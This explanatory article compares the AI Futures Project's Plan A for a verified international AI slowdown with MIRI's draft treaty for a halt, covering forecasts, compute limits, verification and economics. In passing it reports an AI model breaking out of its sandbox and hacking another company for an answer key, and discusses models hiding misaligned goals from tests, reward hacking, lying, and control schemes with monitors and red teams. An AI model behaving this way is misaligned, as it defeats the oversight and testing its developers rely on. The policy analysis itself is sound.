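# An internationally enforced AI slowdown: the most cooperative short-timeline safety plans

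## The idea of an international slowdown and its place among short-timeline plans

An international AI slowdown is a proposed agreement under which the United States, China and other states with large AI programmes would jointly limit the development of the most capable AI systems (the "frontier") for years and verify each other's compliance. No such agreement exists. Its advocates expect AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, within a few years, and they doubt that anyone will know how to do it safely by then. A country that slowed down alone would mostly just let others take the lead. The leading countries would therefore have to slow down together, and because they don't trust each other, each would need a way to check what the others are running in their data centres.

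Some advocates want a slowdown, in which frontier AI keeps advancing at an agreed pace. Others want a halt, in which advances toward superintelligence stop until the danger has passed, but people can go on using the AI they already have.

The most detailed slowdown proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his co-authors were Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025 and ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

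The main text on the other side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, was published in November 2025, eight months earlier. It drafts a treaty for a halt that might last decades. Its four authors, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two groups have had some contact, since the MIRI authors thank Kokotajlo and Larsen for comments on earlier versions.

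### What the plans would slow down

"Compute" refers both to the hardware that developers use to train and run AI and to the amount of calculation involved. Frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. Calculation is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication every second, they would need roughly 16 million years to do that many.

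Developers also get better at using the chips they have. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute through better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. Progress is uneven, though. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

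Finding better methods is skilled work, much of it programming and running experiments, and AI systems do more of it every year. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that automate AI research. For example, a company's models could write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and train the next model, which would then do the same work faster. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that going from full automation of AI research to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year.

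A superintelligence must outperform the best humans at every kind of task, so a system that beat the best mathematicians but could not match a first-rate trial lawyer would not qualify. Kokotajlo adds that a superintelligence would be faster and cheaper than the experts it outperformed. He gave Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, as an example of a system that falls short, because it may beat the best humans at particular kinds of task but not at all of them.

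Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways humans cannot correct. In a partial example from July 2026, an OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the answer key. The example is partial mainly because people found out. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that he worries more about a smarter system that recognises that its goals differ from its developers' and hides this until it no longer needs to. Testing would not reliably catch such a system, because it would be able to pass the tests without revealing its goals.

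### How soon

This matters for policy now only if such systems are close. When Kokotajlo recorded that interview in late July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so he thought it about as likely to come before that date as after. Plan A sets its scenario slightly later, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody intervenes. That is Larsen's median, and Kokotajlo considers it a bit slow.

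It is hard to measure how much of the research AI already does. The AI Futures Project collects several estimates in its mid-2026 forecast update. Anthropic staff, surveyed in April 2026, thought AI made their coding about four times as fast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered these figures too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo settles on a factor of two. Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labour as a whole, not only coding, was 1.7.

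The simplest version of the forecast subtracts one from the speed-up, leaving the part AI adds, which Kokotajlo thinks doubles about every five months. He guesses that a total speed-up of 20 corresponds to an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. With a starting speed-up of two, the part AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Starting from METR's figure of 1.04 instead, or keeping the factor of two but assuming a doubling time of ten months, moves the date to early 2030.

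The answer is fairly sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured well. The five-month figure is based partly on employees' reports of their own productivity, which are probably too high. A constant bias would matter less, because the figure depends on the trend in those reports. Automating coding also wouldn't automate all of the research, since someone would still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

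The forecasts also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. Halstead, his co-author, thinks their model is overconfident and gives a 20% chance that no Automated Coder will exist by 2035. All of these forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention.

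Ajeya Cotra, formerly a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, told Robert Wiblin that AI would probably automate AI research in the early 2030s, and that things would move fast after that. If she is right, governments would have a few more years to reach a deal, but the date is still well before 2040.

Some people reject the premise outright. The journalist Timothy B. Lee said the scenario seemed so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and disagrees, but concedes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is not coming soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it, because such plans have real drawbacks.

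### Lead time, political will and the five plans

If the premise is right, a government's options depend first on how far ahead its companies are. Kokotajlo estimates that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the US government slows its own companies without an international agreement, it can use those six months for safety work, but then it has to let them speed up again or fall behind.

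Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up, so a decade-long pause would require nearly every country to take part.

Getting every country to join takes political will, because leaders would have to accept limits on their own most valuable companies and let a rival's inspectors check compliance. Nobody knows how much political will there will be, so it makes sense to have a plan ready for each level of it. MIRI proposes that states begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full halt as they become willing. The AI Futures Project instead lays out five options for the winner of the 2028 presidential election, which AI dominates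 in its scenario.

In Plan D, short for "default" or "do nothing", companies race to automate their research, and the government helps them for fear that China will do it first.

In Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States is still racing but gives up a few months of its lead to put some guardrails in place. The guardrails have to be modest, because the country would lose the race if they slowed it by more than its lead.

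Plan B adds an effort to hold China back by force or pressure, to create a larger lead that can be used up. The options Kokotajlo describes range from very strict export controls to cyber sabotage to military strikes.

Plan A is the verified slowdown, a deal in which the United States, China and eventually other countries rule out an intelligence explosion, make their frontier research transparent and reach superintelligence around 2040.

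Plan S, "shut it all down", is also a deal, but it would stop frontier development. MIRI's draft comes closest to a worked-out version of this plan.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the options run roughly in order of speed, from D, the fastest, to S, the slowest. The letters therefore don't rank the options by caution. The authors recommend A, which is in the most cooperative tier along with S.

That tier differs from the other three less in goodwill than it might appear. In the short scenarios for B, C and D, the United States negotiates with China, but the talks fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance, and China finds a deal on those terms unacceptable.

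Kokotajlo admits that the chart leaves out some options. For example, it doesn't include the United States slowing down on its own and hoping that China follows.

People who take both Plan A and Plan S seriously have not settled which is better. The Plan A team worries that a full shutdown, as in Plan S, would be harder to sell and less stable, though one member wrote in an AI Futures Project discussion thread that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He hoped that attempting it would produce the evidence to push world leaders into Plan S.

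### A recommendation in the form of a forecast

Plan A is a story with dates that describes "what we think should happen, not what will happen", according to the AI Futures Project announcement. Its authors consider the scenario plausible enough to aim for, but unlikely. It is easy to misread as a prediction because the earlier *AI 2027*, which was one, had the same form.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors stipulate that America makes only good choices. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America whenever they have a reason to. The authors therefore have to argue that China would agree to the deal, but they assume that the American president decides to propose it.

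Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". Plans for handling AI often look fine as a list of principles but turn out not to work when someone writes down, year by year, who does what and how the others respond. That seems right, and it is a good reason to put up with the format. But as Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, pointed out after publication, readers can't easily tell which events the authors are recommending and which they included for realism. Larsen replied that a supplement sorts them.

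The MIRI draft has less of this ambiguity, since a treaty text is not a forecast. It says that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the text is meant to be on hand for when it does. Kokotajlo likewise told Axios, on the day Plan A came out, that a good plan was worth recommending even to people who would probably ignore it. Two months later, in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), foreign-policy experts assessed a proposed slowdown alongside new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

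## The case for a verified slowdown that lets AI development continue

Plan A would have humanity build superintelligence eventually, but not in a race. Kokotajlo listed five problems for Lawfare that a race would cause, in order of how much they worry him. The first is loss of control. The second is concentration of power, because whoever commands the first superintelligences could overpower everyone else, including their own government. The third is a world war, which might start if Russia or China came to believe that American AI was about to undermine its government. The last two are the loss of nearly all jobs and terrorism with engineered diseases.

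Solving either of the first two problems alone could make the other worse. One careful project working in secret might be a reasonable way to avoid loss of control, but whoever ran it would have enormous power. Giving everyone the technology as fast as possible might be enough to prevent that concentration of power, but it would then be very hard for anybody to slow down. Plan A is meant to address both problems, which explains some of its odder features.

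### Four principles

The first principle is to gain time. Governments would ban intelligence explosions, and AI would keep improving at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend) will probably take more than a year, even with a lot of help from AI. Delays would add up, because developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart a training run with a different design.

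Kokotajlo also expects safe systems to need more compute. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, called a chain of thought, which developers can read. Models might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", internal representations that nobody can read. In his hypothetical example, neuralese is five times as efficient, so a company that sticks with readable text needs five times the compute for the same result and would lose a race. If every company has to use readable text, they all simply reach that result later.

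Training data is a more mundane example. Some of the coding exercises companies train models on are impossible to solve in the intended way, so a model can only earn its reward by cheating. Companies look for these exercises and remove them, but a race makes other work more urgent.

The second principle is total research transparency. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Outside scientists could then look for problems, and each country could check that the others were keeping the rules. Kokotajlo also sees transparency as a check on power. He mentions an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was more likely to recommend a job if the employer was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. Outsiders can't currently tell whether Anthropic put that bias there on purpose. With the training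 records they often could, though he admits some cases would stay unclear.

Kokotajlo says some of his co-authors thought full transparency would be nice to have, but that more normal auditing would probably be enough. Critics also doubt that telling the whole world how to build better AI is a good way to slow AI development.

The third principle is to diffuse AI broadly, so that several companies in several countries have AIs of similar strength. This mostly follows from buying time and publishing the research. If AI improves at an ordinary pace and the leaders publish their methods, a company six months behind can catch up. In an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could become permanent.

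The fourth principle is to keep the progress reversible. Plan A lets countries go on building data centres, so if the deal collapsed after a few years, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute to race with as when they signed. This compute overhang could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Plan A therefore calls for the United States and China to be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal, which would put everyone roughly back where they started. A lot depends on whether this would work, because the plan itself creates the overhang.

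### What companies could and could not do

Plan A has two types of data centre. One runs finished models for customers (inference). Kokotajlo thinks it is technically possible to make these centres extremely inefficient for training, for example by limiting the bandwidth between chips. The other is for training and research, and new chips would go there. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure the operators log and publish everything.

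The deal would forbid companies from training frontier models anywhere else, letting AIs automate AI research as fast as possible, or exceeding an agreed ceiling on capability. Chip makers could sell only to licensed customers. Governments would add further bans as problems came up. If other governments saw in the published logs that a company had started work on neuralese, for instance, they could press for the work to stop. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and would argue with the others case by case about what is acceptable.

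According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling them for business use during the slowdown. Customers' conversations would be as private as they are now. The authors also advise against publishing the weights of frontier models, which are the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who had the weights could remove the safeguards, and a covert project could use the model for its own research.

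The line between the two types of data centre is somewhat blurry, because an AI agent that writes code for a research project is doing inference. A company could therefore try to do some of its automated research in the private data centres. But the experiments would still need a lot of compute for training, and the company would have to run them where everyone could see them.

### From 2029 to 2040

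In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, but nothing seriously changes the race until 2029, when the United States and China make their deal. All frontier development then stops for about six months while they set up the verification system. Six months looks optimistic, since Kokotajlo himself estimates that a crash programme to build transparent data centres with working monitors would take six to 18 months, and Alexander thinks the technology needs one to two years. So the schedule probably works only if someone starts work on the equipment before the deal.

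From 2030, companies train new models under the capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together at the same rate. Much of the progress comes from more compute. The deal would also try to slow algorithmic progress, as a reply in the AI Futures Project discussion thread stresses.

By about 2035, AIs are as good as top human professionals in practically every field, a level they would have reached in 2030 without the deal. The governments then stop raising the ceiling, and this second pause lasts until researchers have solved alignment. These dates are approximate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo puts the second pause in the mid-2030s at one point and in the late 2030s at another. Alexander has it start in the mid-2030s and last about ten years, which would end it well after 2040.

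This matters less than it might seem, because the governments can extend the pause past 2040 if alignment remains unsolved. In the story they solve it, and around 2040 they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs they trust. Human leaders still decide policy, but the AI in charge of the nuclear missiles would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, mostly for the sake of the plot. Alexander writes that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

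The start date is a bigger problem than the end date. Kokotajlo himself forecasts about an even chance that companies will fully automate AI research before the deal. This is one reason he now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first.

Alexander gives several reasons not to go much more slowly, even if slower is safer. He thinks the most serious risk is that the deal falls apart before anyone has made use of it. A covert project with a small number of hidden chips might also reach dangerous AI, which the authors calculate would take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training that takes a city-sized data centre today might eventually take only a university lab's hardware, and then nobody could verify compliance. The world also has to survive nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers in the meantime,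 and advanced AI could help with those. He thinks this last consideration would allow a slightly longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

Kokotajlo adds that a country in Plan A can adjust its speed. If it suspects a covert project, it can let the open projects move faster to stay ahead. It shouldn't speed them up too much, since the covert project is probably stealing much of its progress from them.

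### Why pause at the level of top experts

The idea is to stop at a level where AIs are weak enough for people to control and strong enough to do most of the alignment research.

"Control" here means stopping an AI from doing harm even if it wants to. Several AIs from different companies would monitor everything each AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams would train AIs to get past the monitors, and engineers would fix the weaknesses this exposed. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for AIs up to about human level, because a human expert can still review an AI's work and say what it should have done, which nobody could do for a superintelligence.

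He expects that once such a system is running, people will find that their AIs are misaligned. The AIs might have vices such as occasional lying, though they won't be evil. Researchers can then do fairly ordinary science by changing the training, seeing how the AIs change, and getting better at reading what goes on inside them. After a couple of years and a huge investment, he is optimistic that they would have AIs that are honest for reasons the researchers understand. He calls these AIs aligned but not robustly so, because no one could prove that they would stay honest in untested situations, or that any AIs they built would also be honest.

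The AIs would then work on the robust solution. They might design systems that people can understand from the ground up, or that mathematicians can prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could manage this in a decade on their own. But a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do a hundred billion years of human thinking in one year, and he finds it plausible that researchers could finish in a few years with that much help. The speedup would probably be smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because a billion researchers can't all work on the next step at once and some experiments can't be sped up.

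According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI doubt an earlier step. They think officials will at some point approve AIs that seem aligned but aren't, so the honest workforce will never exist. Kokotajlo also considers this the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in the first years. The capability level chosen for the pause creates another problem. An AI that matches the top experts at everything also matches the top AI researchers, so the pause would have to hold for years while anyone who broke the rules could start an intelligence explosion.

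The AI Futures Project has tried out parts of this in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Of about 100 games, around ten started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In one that went badly, the players restricted compute more and more tightly but had no transparency about its use. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't do automated alignment research, so after a couple of years nobody knew much more than before. Then a new administration let companies go at full speed, and misaligned AIs took over. These games are some evidence, though fairly weak, for using a slowdown to do research instead of just waiting. There were only about ten, their outcomes depend on what the players find plausible, and they skipped the difficult step of getting both countries interested.

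### An economy that doubles every year

During the second pause, AIs stop getting smarter, but companies can keep making more of them. The authors think this would be enough to produce the fastest economic growth in history.

They argue that if AIs can do any desk job, and robots can later do physical work, then each new chip or robot is in effect a new worker. The human population grows by at most a couple of percent a year, while this artificial workforce would grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots, a rate Kokotajlo puts at one or two doublings a year.

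Suppose people produce 100 units of output a year and machines produce 1. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the machine part doubles each year, the whole economy grows by about 4% in the first year, and hardly anyone notices a difference. After about seven years, the machines produce as much as the people, and the economy grows by about 52% a year. Three or four years later, the machines produce ten times as much as the people, and growth is about 91%.

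In the scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then start to worry about growing too fast and limit themselves to about one doubling a year. Under a cap-and-trade system, they fix the total amount of compute and the number of robots, and companies buy and sell permits. One worry is military. Alexander points out that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would outgrow the Chinese one by a factor of nine in ten years. Governments therefore also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all of them can monitor.

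A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a scenario footnote in which the world economy grows by "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The reader suspects a typo. The intended figure is presumably a factor of 200, or an average of about 70% a year, which fits the other numbers.

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizens' dividend", which the government funds with its permit revenue. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The second figure is hard to take at face value, because it implies a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubles every year would only quadruple. The dividend is pegged to compute, which might grow faster than everything else, and the figure depends heavily on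 how one adjusts for prices when most goods are nearly free. The principle that people should get a share doesn't depend on the exact number.

Most economists expect far slower growth than Plan A does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, cites a mainstream estimate that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and says several others are comparable. Even in its own extreme scenario, GDP is only 32% higher by 2030. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios go up to 18% growth a year. Plan A's figure is almost five times the top of Korinek's range.

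Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which jobs AI can do. The low forecasts are for AI that helps with some tasks, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do all of them and don't refute the 85% forecast. But that forecast does require AI to be able to do nearly all tasks. If the law or customers require people to keep doing some essential work, that work will slow the rest, and growth could be far below 85% even with very capable AI.

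Thezvi finds the economic projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive without them. That seems mostly right, since buying time for alignment research doesn't require the economy to double. Growth does help sustain the deal, though, because voters who get a large and rising dividend have a reason to keep supporting it. With slower growth the dividend would be smaller, although more people would presumably still have jobs.

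### Is this a slowdown at all?

Kokotajlo largely agrees with the objection that none of this is slow. He says Plan A is a pause in some senses but not in others, and he thinks people are right to find this confusing. Even if AI progress stopped today, he would expect the next 20 years to bring a change as big as the internet, because companies have barely begun to use the models they have. Under Plan A, people would go through much more than that in one decade. He expects this to be "very bewildering and scary", and he concedes that avoiding the upheaval is an advantage of Plan S.

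He thinks society would change less than you would expect from the economic numbers, because people would still think at their usual speed. But they would be talking all day to AIs that think 100 times as fast, so he expects politics and ideologies to change a great deal anyway.

Others object that the plan is too slow, and Alexander answers them with the same growth figures. People hoping for double-digit growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth, and those hoping for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get one by 2035.

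Both objections are about the economy, but Plan A mainly slows the growth in each AI's capabilities. That is the right thing to slow if you worry most about loss of control. If your main worry is jobs, or institutions that can't keep up, Plan A protects you from superintelligence in 2030 but still leaves nearly everyone out of work by 2037. The dividend replaces lost income, but it's much less clear what would replace the bargaining power people have when governments need them as workers and soldiers. Kokotajlo himself lists the loss of that power as part of the jobs problem.

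### Which parts the authors recommend

As a rule of thumb, Kokotajlo treats the main proposals as recommendations and everything else as a guess about what would happen if governments adopted them. By that rule, the four core principles are recommendations. The limit of one doubling a year is not one of those principles, and the 8% employment figure is purely a prediction.

Some elements of the scenario are part recommendation and part prediction. For example, Washington extends the citizens' dividend to the rest of the world as foreign aid, but pays foreigners less than Americans. The authors recommend including some foreign aid in the dividend, but not that ratio, which is what they think the United States would realistically do. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

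Estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from about 5% to 20% among its authors. Kokotajlo raised his from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face hack, and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestricted race, from 30% to 20%. He thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of Plan A. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Greenblatt argues that the plan would still work reasonably well if governments carried out only part of it, and that verification and very strong transparency would accomplish quite a lot on their own.

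Kokotajlo has also said he would lean towards Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep a deal going for decades. He would want something faster if a ten-year slowdown turned out to mean simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world.

Kokotajlo would put domestic regulation first if he rewrote the scenario, but he is unsure what else he would change. The ending, in which superintelligence transforms human life, put many readers off, and part of him thinks the scenario should have left it out. But he also thinks people ought to be alarmed by it and work out what they would want instead. He also wonders about how the scenario discusses China. It describes a race because that is how people in Washington see it. Ngo objected that this reinforces a harmful story, since a country that loses control of its AIs hasn't won anything, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare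 that Ngo may be right.

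## The case for halting progress toward superintelligence altogether

Plan A works only if officials can tell which AIs are safe enough to use for alignment work. People who favour a halt think nobody can tell this yet, and that it is dangerous to find out by building ever more capable systems.

Scher and colleagues base this view on how developers make AI. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. Developers can't tell from these numbers why the model did something, or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. They also can't write in a goal by hand. Models still lie to users, cheat on tasks and give in to jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get around a model's restrictions), even though developers have tried hard to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems,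 when people may not get a second try.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The figure therefore has some support among AI researchers, though they have no track record of forecasting extinction. A 10% risk is also a better argument against racing than against Plan A, which aims to reduce the same risk. To prefer a halt, you have to think that Plan A would leave much of the danger in place.

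Scher and colleagues wrote before Plan A came out, but they discuss its central bet that AIs can do most of the alignment research. They argue that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. The early AIs would also have to be either already aligned or controllable despite being misaligned, and they consider both unlikely on the face of it. They concede that the approach might work if developers were much more cautious than today. Plan A would supply some of that caution, so this argument is stronger against companies in a race than against a verified slowdown.

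Supporters of a halt also want to stop well before models become dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, the speaker says, "We also don't know where the line is". Crossing that line would be hard to undo, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

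### Fewer judgments to get wrong

A halt would also require less of regulators. Under Plan A, governments would have to decide repeatedly whether a new training method or a slightly smarter model was acceptable.

One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thread doubts that regulators could slow AI research by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff and a pile of unrelated complaints, and by the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter trusts governments much more to control chips and factories, which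 are physical objects.

The invented story illustrates a real gap. Another critic, responding to the AI Futures Project, complains that Plan A explains in great detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no procedure for making decisions. Under a flat limit on training, an inspector only has to check a number.

### MIRI's limits on training

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so their draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly.

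The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only methods from an approved list, which would make it harder to slip a new discovery into a legal run. People could train anything below 10²² FLOP without reporting it.

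The draft sets a separate limit for existing models, banning post-training (further training of a finished model) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have public weights, so no government could take them back, but governments could try to stop people from changing them much.

These limits are strict by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art, took three times the maximum compute allowed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by then, starting with GPT-4.

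But fixed compute limits become less restrictive the longer governments wait. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. A deal signed in 2029, as in Plan A's scenario, would need lower limits to have the same effect. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would let a technical body adjust the limits.

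### What an unregistered cluster could train

The draft requires owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen is therefore the most that anyone could legally keep out of the inspectors' sight, and it's possible to work out what a cheat could do with them:

training time = FLOP limit / (chips × operations per second × utilisation)

An H100 can theoretically do 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit format that Scher and colleagues assume. They also assume 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips reach half their theoretical speed in practice, and call this realistic but optimistic.

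Sixteen chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the other limits takes 10 and 100 times as long.

| Limit in the draft | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training above this needs approval | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Ban on post-training above this | 10²³ | 73 days |
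| Ban on all training above this | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could easily break the reporting rule, and in under three months could reach the limit for modifying a downloaded model. Training a new model at the banned scale would take long enough to deter most people. All of these times would double with the 16-bit format.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would take under three hours. The training limits therefore have little effect unless governments can find the chips.

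Limits on hardware also do little if training methods keep improving. If training became three times as efficient each year, the 16 chips could train the equal of a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today in 81 days after two years, and in nine days after four. Eventually people could train such a model on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore think a halt has to restrict research as well as hardware, though they aren't happy about it.

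### Chips, research and everyday use

Countries would have 120 days to find their covered chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

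Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while a university with a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but the United States and China could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

The restricted research falls into four groups:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
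- ways of spreading training across many places so as to escape monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Officials would sort the topics within these groups into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues compare this with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

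Deciding which research to restrict makes a halt much less simple. Suppose a drug company finds a way to train its protein model with a tenth of the compute. The draft treaty allows research on specific applications, but the same method might work on language models, which would make it one of the most dangerous discoveries the treaty covers. Under a halt, someone would mostly have to judge whether research like this is general, rather than whether an AI is safe. A single mistake about whether research is general would probably do less damage than a mistake about whether an AI is safe, but a series of them could still bring dangerous training within reach of a small cluster.

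Most current uses of AI could continue. Companies could keep running existing models such as today's ChatGPT, and the draft encourages specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions from the 10²⁴ limit. But if inspectors couldn't confirm what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

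The draft's weakest point by now may be that it lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. About a year later, Greenblatt estimated that AI was multiplying AI research labour by 1.7. Governments that halted training now would probably also have to watch for people using existing models for banned research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than training.

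### The book's treaty and Plan S

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty text that accompanies the book, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP limits and 16-chip limit as MIRI's November draft, though the book itself gives eight chips as a clearly safe number.

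The two texts differ more in whose approval they require. The book's treaty would set up a new international agency under a 15-member council, while the November draft leaves the main decisions to the United States and China. Under the book's treaty, if the agency doesn't respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the company may go ahead unless the agency has asked for more time. Under the November draft, the run is blocked if either country's inspector doesn't respond. The November rule is safer if the inspectors are overworked, but it would also let one country hold up the other's harmless projects.

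The book's treaty also restricts more research. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Officials would find the broader rule easier to apply because they wouldn't have to guess where an improvement might lead, but it could also cover a technique that only makes chatbots cheaper to run. The book's treaty comes with advice against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues offer a staged path.

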